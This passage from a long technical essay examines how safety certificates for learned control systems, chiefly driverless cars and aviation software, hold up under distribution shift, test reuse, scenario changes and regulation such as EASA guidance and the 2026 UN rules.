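To estimate S, Dean and colleagues take extra samples around each training example and measure how quickly the error changes. If the samples are a tenth of the radius apart, each example needs about 1,000 samples for three state variables and about a million for six. They must also assume a limit on how abruptly the error can change between samples. Their basic setting assumes that the state alone determines the image, so it doesn't cover snow, which changes the image while the car stays where it is.

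A controller can also try to stay near its data without any equations, for example by estimating how common each combination of state and action is in the data and avoiding the rare ones. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can fail. A car may approach a bend with a combination of speed and pedal position that is common in the data, but if the data contain no example of anyone taking the bend that fast, every available action will be unfamiliar once the car reaches it.

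Their solution is to score an action by the rarest situation that must follow it, assuming the best choices from then on:

G(s, a) = smallest, over all later actions, of the largest value of −log P met along the way

P is the density of the training data at a state and action. An action with a density of 0.5 that leads unavoidably to a density of 0.01 is worse than an action with a density of 0.2 that can be followed by others at 0.2. From any state-action pair with G ≤ −log c, some next action always keeps G at or below −log c, so the controller can stay where the density is at least c for as long as it runs.

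How much freedom this leaves depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outward without correction. The controller can keep the system in the densest region from only a small set of starting states when the data come from random actions centred on zero, but from most of the region when they come from a noisy stabilising controller.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong even where its data are dense. In practice they also have to learn G from the same data, so G may be inaccurate in the sparse regions it is supposed to identify. A controller can avoid only the unfamiliar states that its own actions lead to, not those caused by outside changes such as the weather.

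L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, estimates disturbances while the machine runs. The controller predicts the next state, compares it with the measured one, treats the difference as a disturbance, and cancels it. A filter removes corrections too fast for the actuators. If a gust's push on an aircraft changes by at most 2 m/s² per second, a filter with a delay of 0.1 seconds leaves up to about 0.2 m/s² uncorrected, plus a smaller amount for the time between measurements. The engineer can compute this remainder before the flight and without training data, but the guarantee holds only if the rate at which disturbances change is limited and the state is measured reliably. If a camera reports a car half a metre to the left of its true position, the controller will hold the car half a metre off course.

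### Whether worst-case proofs escape the statistical limits

A proof that covers every disturbance up to a limit w involves no sample size and no δ. If w is correct, the machine is always safe, which no amount of testing could establish. But the engineer has to justify w, and if she estimates it from data, the guarantee depends on statistics again. Suppose she sets w to the largest of 10,000 independent recorded gusts. If the weather does not change, she can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 future gusts will exceed w. The safety guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

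The inductive step therefore now lies in the disturbance limit, the machine's equations or the bound on perception errors. This can be an improvement, because some of these premises have much stronger support than a driving log provides.

| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| Tyres cannot brake harder than friction allows | Mechanics and a measurement of friction |
| The car's equations are accurate to within r | Mechanics and track tests |
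| Gusts stay below w | Weather records over decades |
| The camera's position error stays below a limit | Test images |
| The camera detects every pedestrian | Test images |
| A driver who yields does not then speed up | Traffic law and recorded behaviour |

The premises at the top of the table rest on well-tested physics, but no comparable law covers detection. Although optics limits how finely a camera can locate an object, it does not guarantee that a network will recognise a pedestrian in a costume. With a learned perception system, the worst-case proof therefore depends on a statistical premise and brings the system no closer to the 10⁻⁹ target.

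An engineer can sometimes replace the weak premise. A radar measures distance from the travel time of radio waves, and an aircraft can carry sensors with well-understood failure modes. Driving more slowly, as happens with an oversized forecast disc, also reduces reliance on the camera. Both changes make the guarantee depend more on premises supported by physics, but they reduce speed or require more hardware.

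### Road users who adapt to the controller

Most of these methods still assume that some part of the problem is independent of the controller. Tabbara and colleagues draw starting states from a fixed distribution, and Dixit and colleagues draw rooms from one. But the distribution of environments can depend on the controller too. For example, pedestrians may learn that a fleet of automated cars always stops for them and begin to step out in front of it. Suppose this happens in 1 in 1,000 drives during certification and 20 in 1,000 a year later, and the car fails in 1% of such drives. The failure rate from this cause rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per drive, although nobody has changed the software.

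If the cases are whole drives among real people, they already include each driver's immediate reaction to the car, which answers part of this objection. A simulator includes these reactions only if its builders modelled them correctly. Drivers' slow learning across many drives is harder to address, because it makes next year's drives different from this year's.

One reply is to treat adaptation as another loop and check whether it settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues built their method on an earlier one (2025) for planning among agents who react to the planner. Suppose a planner leaves a gap of G metres to the car ahead, and at that gap it needs 20 + 0.5G metres to cover 99% of the drivers who cut in. An engineer who starts with 20 metres and recalibrates repeatedly gets 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, approaching 40. If the required gap were 20 + 1.2G, it would grow without end. This approach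 works if people respond weakly enough, but the strength of their response depends on human behaviour and can't be derived from equations of motion. Data from the first months of a service may also be poor evidence of how people will respond years later.

An operator can instead expand in stages and collect a new sample at each stage. A fleet that grows from 100 cars to 200 probably changes local people's habits less than one that grows from 100 to 10,000, so the last certificate is a better guide to the next stage. The operator still has to assume a limit on the change between stages, and certifying each stage takes as many drives as the first. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per drive, people's habits could change long before the fleet completed those drives.

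Worst-case limits on pedestrian movement are the only response that needs no assumption about how people learn, because trusting the car does not raise a person's top running speed. But like the disc based on tyre grip, these limits leave a car too little room in a city. Driving at normal speed requires assuming that most pedestrians will not step out, and they have less reason to stay off the road when the fleet always stops.

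## Certificates tied to a benchmark or an operating domain

A benchmark-relative certificate is a safety claim based on performance on a fixed set of tests. It holds for the conditions those tests represent, and extending it to the road requires several more assumptions. Regulators rely on past tests because they have to approve a car before pedestrians have had time to get used to it.

### From a test result to a safety claim

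Suppose a company's car completes 1,000 test drives without a failure. The argument that it is safe enough to sell runs as follows.

1. The system passed the tests. Here it failed in none of 1,000 drives.
2. The tests are a random sample from a stated distribution, such as all drives in Phoenix in 2025.
3. Drives in operation follow that distribution.
4. Nobody tuned the system to these tests, or chose the tests to suit the system.
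5. The system on the road is the one that took the tests.

Conclusion: with 95% confidence, the system fails in at most 0.3% of drives in operation.

The test results show only that the system passed, and only if the records are accurate. If an annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, the test counts as a pass. The other premises are claims about how people chose the tests, what the traffic will be like and which software the cars will run.

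### How the premises fail

Tests often cover the conditions that are easiest to stage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, first rated automatic braking for pedestrians on a test track in daylight. In 2022 it found that cars with these systems had 27% fewer real-world pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer on unlit roads at night. The institute has since added tests in the dark.

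The usual remedy is to compare the test set with a list of the conditions in which the system will work. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes software that does part of this comparison by turning a list of operating conditions into precise descriptions and searching driving datasets for them. However, finding night drives in a dataset does not show that they appear in the right proportion.

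Even a representative sample goes out of date as the seasons change. The raw recordings of KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark, come from five days in and around Karlsruhe between 26 September and 3 October 2011. The midday sun there is about 38° above the horizon at that time of year, compared with about 18° in late December. Suppose low sun causes glare in 0.5% of encounters during the test period and 5% in December, and the detector misses 2% of vehicles in glare and 0.01% otherwise. The miss rate then rises from 0.02% to 0.11%. The regulator can limit the approval to the tested season, or an engineer can collect data for a full year, although that data won't cover differences between that year and the next.

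Repeated use of one test set is harder to notice. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of drives. Its chance of completing 1,000 test drives without a failure is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. If a company tests 100 versions with this same failure rate, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. The company could then advertise an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate of a system that fails in 0.5% of drives.

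An examiner can correct for this if she tells the company only whether each version passed. As long as every answer is "failed", the company learns nothing it could not have planned for, so the series amounts to a list of 100 systems fixed in advance. Dividing δ by 100 gives a valid limit:

ln(100/0.05) / 1,000 = 0.76%

If she also reports the number of failures each time, the next version can depend on which of about 1,000 possible counts she reported. By the tenth attempt, the company could have received any of about 1,000⁹ sequences of counts, and the same calculation gives a limit of 6.5%, compared with 0.53% if she reports only pass or fail. The 6.5% limit is a worst case that few companies would come near. But if the company sees the failed drives themselves, it can write a special rule for each one, and then a pass is no evidence about other drives.

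In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose original test images researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. The stable ranking is some reassurance that reused test images can still be used to compare models. The drop in accuracy is still a concern for safety certificates, because the researchers had tried to repeat the original selection procedure and obtained a very different error rate.

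The best protection is a test set that the developers have never seen. The National Academies recommend that a separate team handle verification, write its own data requirements and collect its own data.

After a software update, the system on the road is no longer the one that was approved. In October 2021, Tesla sent a group of customers an update to its driver-assistance software, and some of their cars braked for no reason. The company quickly withdrew the update and recalled nearly 12,000 cars.

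Repeating every test for every release would solve the problem at great expense. A cheaper check is to replay recorded drives of the old version and compute what the new version would have done. Until the moment their outputs first differ, both versions would have driven identically, so under unchanged conditions

new failure probability per drive ≤ old failure probability + share of drives with any difference

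The engineer can estimate the share of frames in which the old and new outputs differ, without knowing which output was right. The method suits a change to a rarely used function. But retraining a network changes its outputs at least slightly in nearly every frame, so the share is close to 100% and the bound is useless.

### Operational design domains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or airspace. A driverless taxi might have an ODD of city streets in Phoenix in any weather except dust storms. The operator promises to keep the car inside the ODD, and the certificate applies only there.

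In European aviation, "ODD" has a narrower meaning. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses it only for the conditions under which the learned component must work, and calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. In their framework, the ODD includes both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter, because engineers use it to choose training data and to check that the data are complete and representative. For a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice to pilots, their method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts. The extra detail makes gaps in the data easier to find, but does not itself show that the system is safer.

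Including distributions matters because a list of permitted conditions doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Two taxi services with the same ODD can therefore have different operational profiles, and so different failure rates.

Software can check the limits of an ODD written in a standard format. OpenODD, a specification from the standards body ASAM, distinguishes the domain a system was designed for, the domain where someone wants to use it, and the current conditions. Before deployment, a program could check whether a new city falls within the designed domain, and during a drive it could check whether the current weather does.

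Checking during a drive whether a car is within its operational design domain (ODD) requires reliable sensing. The National Academies point out that a car may use computer vision to check for fog, and that errors in this check can threaten safety. A company can obtain a better certificate by excluding fog from the ODD, without changing the car, but passengers benefit only if the car stays out of fog.

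### A certificate divided by scenario

Scenario-based certification divides the operating domain into kinds of situation and sets a failure bound for each. The overall bound is their weighted sum:

overall failure probability ≤ sum over scenarios of (share of encounters × failure bound)

In the following illustration, roadworks become more common at the expense of clear roads.

| Scenario | Failure bound | Share in the tests | Contribution | Later share | Later contribution |
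|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10⁻⁶ | 0.900 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.891 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Heavy rain | 10⁻⁵ | 0.099 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.099 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Roadworks | 10⁻² | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Roadworks account for one encounter in a thousand but 84% of the overall failure rate. If their share of encounters rises to 1%, the overall rate becomes more than eight times as high, even though the car drives exactly as before in each scenario. This increase could not be predicted from a single pooled failure rate.

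The bound of 10⁻² may reflect limited testing rather than bad driving at roadworks, since 300 roadworks encounters without a failure would support the same bound at 95% confidence. The table therefore also shows the engineer where more testing would lower the total most. For all three bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, she needs about 98.3% confidence in each.

She may be able to set upper limits on the future shares even if she doesn't know them. Suppose roadworks will make up at most 2% of encounters and heavy rain at most 20%. In the worst case, both reach their maximum and the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. If the regulator tolerates 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout this range, the roadworks bound has to fall to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. That would take about 3,500 roadworks encounters without a failure, which a company could collect by deliberately visiting roadworks. Without any limit on the shares, every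 encounter might take place at roadworks, so the car would have to meet the tolerance in each scenario separately.

### The National Academies' recommendations

The National Academies study supports this general approach and describes scenario-driven development, in which engineers begin with a catalogue of scenarios for the whole operating domain. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much training data the component needs and how that data should vary. They then verify, scenario by scenario, the component's error rate, its uncertainty estimates, and its ability to recognise novel inputs and the edge of the domain.

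For future benchmarks, the National Academies propose that each dataset include the severity of possible harm in each scenario. A developer would receive a range of probability distributions over the scenarios and have to keep the risk, defined as harm times probability, below a tolerance under all of them. This adds harm to the worst-case calculation above. The National Academies present the proposal as a research task, not as a rule ready for use in certification. They also warn that a single model robust to every distribution may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggest research on models that adapt while they run.

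The study concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that engineers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. Verifying each scenario separately improves on verifying a single average because it protects against changes in the mix of scenarios. It offers less protection against changes within a scenario. For example, if every tested roadworks site used cones and the next one has a worker waving a flag, the roadworks bound no longer applies.

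The study recommends an exhaustive catalogue, but it also describes many operating domains as open worlds, where new kinds of object will appear even on permitted roads in permitted weather. It therefore proposes that engineers continually detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. Until they have done this for a new kind of object, the car operates without a test result for it.

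### Scenarios missing from the list

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not with a person under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

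Statistics can't describe a scenario that nobody has recorded, but it can estimate how often unrecorded scenarios will occur. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. A type with probability p occurs exactly once in n encounters with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the type is absent from n − 1 encounters and then turns up in the next. Summed over all types, N₁/n is therefore correct on average for a log one encounter shorter, and this difference is negligible in a large log.

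If 40 types occur exactly once in 100,000 encounters, about 0.04% of future encounters will be of unseen types. In the worst case, the car fails in all of them, which adds 4 × 10⁻⁴ to the total, over 30 times the original 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the scenarios in the table.

The car will probably handle most new situations. To estimate how many, the operator can count the failures that occurred when the fleet first met each type of situation. If the car failed in 1% of these first encounters, unseen types would add only 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimated risk of failure. But this assumes that future new situations are no harder than past ones. The National Academies note that engineers cannot test such an assumption for detectors of novel inputs before deployment.

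The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. It approaches 100% if the engineer classifies encounters by the colour and load of every lorry, because almost all of them are then unique, and it is zero if she puts every encounter into one category. She needs types within which the car performs about equally well, but how its performance varies is part of what she is trying to find out. The estimate applies only while traffic comes from the same distribution. An engineer could not have used a 2016 log of US streets to estimate how often cars would meet shared electric scooters, which appeared there in 2017.

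The National Academies ask whether engineers can estimate the number of object classes missing from the training data. The total probability of those classes is easier to estimate than their number, because any dataset could be missing millions of classes if each is rare enough. The total probability is also more useful for safety.

When people write a list of scenarios by thinking of hazards, they can instead estimate how many are missing by comparing two teams' lists. Suppose two teams independently list 80 and 75 scenarios, with 60 in common. The second team found three quarters of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are 75/0.75, or 100, in total. The two lists together contain 95, so about five are missing. The National Academies recommend comparing independent teams as a check on requirements, though they do not propose this calculation. The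 true number of missing scenarios is probably higher, because teams with similar training overlook similar things, just as independently written programs fail on the same hard inputs.

### What regulators and standards require

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should explain how they selected and labelled their data and why the data are representative. They should show that the model works on new data within its declared domain and that validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. They should explain how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. The amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk.

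Werner and colleagues note that EASA's guidance sets these objectives without specifying methods to meet them. A two-year research project for the agency looked for such methods, and EASA lists data representativeness and guarantees of generalisation among its main subjects. In slides on the project, EASA observed that completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed and that few tools exist to assess them. Applicants therefore have to argue that their data are representative without an agreed test for representativeness.

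The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aviation products that use machine learning. Werner and colleagues report that the standard uses a concept similar to EASA's operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. If regulators accept the finished standard as a way to show compliance, it could provide some of the missing methods.

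For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle a situation. Manufacturers following it must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 extends vehicle safety engineering to AI components, including dataset quality and monitoring in operation. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) calls ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for data-driven AI, because ODDs are hard to specify mathematically and learned systems are statistical black boxes. The criticism appears in a flyer for TNO's own work on testing, so TNO has an interest in the conclusion, but ODDs are indeed hard to specify. ISO has also published a broader technical specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*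 (2025).

The United Nations' vehicle regulators adopted their first rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the evidence as simulation, track and real-world tests, a safety case, a safety management system, and monitoring after deployment. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules prescribe no single performance metric.

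| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Published as a proposal in November 2025; EASA still described them as a proposal in September 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper on AI, Issue 03 | Published as a proposal in June 2026; EASA took comments until 12 August |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft open for comment from August 2025; target dates for publication in June or December 2026 |
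| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |

The dates for ARP6983/ED-324 come from EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and a EUROCAE list of planned documents. The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. EASA is moving towards more specific rules, as Ryan reported in September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

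None of the requirements described here sets a numerical limit on how far operating conditions may differ from the test data. A safety case lets the manufacturer choose a suitable argument, which makes sense for machines as different as a taxi and a collision-avoidance system, but much then depends on how skilfully the regulator questions that argument. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

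### Monitoring after approval

Monitoring can reveal that a certificate no longer applies. If a fleet has 100,000 encounters a day and the failure rates equal the bounds in the scenario table, the operator expects about 1.2 failures a day under the original mix and about 10 after roadworks become more common. An alarm triggered by five failures in one day would go off on fewer than 1% of days under the original mix, and would have about a 97% chance of going off on the first day after the change. By the end of that day, about ten failures would have occurred. That may be acceptable if a failure is a needless stop or a close pass, but not if it is a collision with a pedestrian.

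Counting scenarios is safer than counting failures. If roadworks encounters rose from 100 a day to 1,000, the operator could notice within an hour or two and suspend service near roadworks before the extra failures accumulated. This works only for listed scenarios that the cars recognise. A new kind of situation may show up only as an unexplained near miss.

Monitoring is slow for very rare failures. At a certified rate of 10⁻⁸ per encounter, the same fleet would average one failure every 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. If the rate rose tenfold, the average would be one every 100 days, and a single failure would still be weak evidence of an increase. Conditions and software will usually change several times before there are enough failures to detect one.

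The practice is also less developed than pre-approval testing. The National Academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned components during deployment and operation. In May 2026, a month before the rules were adopted, the UN working group was still working on practical in-service monitoring, system updates and the thresholds for those updates, according to a work list from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

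### Whether a relative certificate is enough

Defenders of certificates tied to a benchmark or an operating domain can point out that engineering has never offered any other kind. A bridge has a weight limit, an aircraft has a flight envelope, and a medicine is approved for patients like those in its trials. A person can get a driving licence after less than an hour on the road with an examiner, and a test taken in July does not cover driving in snow. In each case, society relies on the limits of the approval, reports of trouble and the power to withdraw approval. Requiring safety under all possible conditions would keep every useful machine off the market, including some that would save lives.

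Critics answer that these limits are far easier to observe than those of a learned driving system. A lorry driver can read the weight limit and weigh the lorry, but there is no comparable way to measure how far a street scene is from the training data. The driving examiner also relies on long experience of how people drive after passing the test. A new software release has no such history, and if it differs a lot from the last release, the earlier record cannot be assumed to apply. All the cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a new situation can cause problems for all of them at once, as happened with requests to remote workers during the power cut in San Francisco.

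I think the critics are right that declaring a domain does not keep unlisted situations from occurring, but this alone does not make a relative certificate inadequate. Much depends on how often those situations occur and how often the system fails in them. If they make up one in a million encounters and the system fails in 1% of them, they would add only 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate. If they make up one in a thousand, they would add 10⁻⁵ at the same 1%, nearly as much as all the scenarios in the table together.

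The dispute also depends on how much harm occurs before the operator can react. Near misses and changes in the mix of scenarios may give enough warning to restrict the service, but some failures give little warning, or people misread it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Monitoring revealed the problem after that crash, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a change to the software, and a second crash in March 2019 happened before the change was ready. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software contained no learned predictor, and the certification had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault quickly and correctly.

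Recall works best when the operator can stop the machines without creating another danger. A company can keep parked taxis from starting, but it can't withdraw a flight controller mid-flight. Where a first failure may kill many people, the evidence has to be strong before approval. For a slow delivery robot that mostly fails by blocking pavements, a relative certificate with close monitoring may well be enough.

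Independent investigators could settle more of this dispute if operators reported the first appearance of each new type of situation, how the system handled it, and how long the correction took. Crash reports omit the new situations that the system handled well, so they cannot show what share of all new situations leads to failure.
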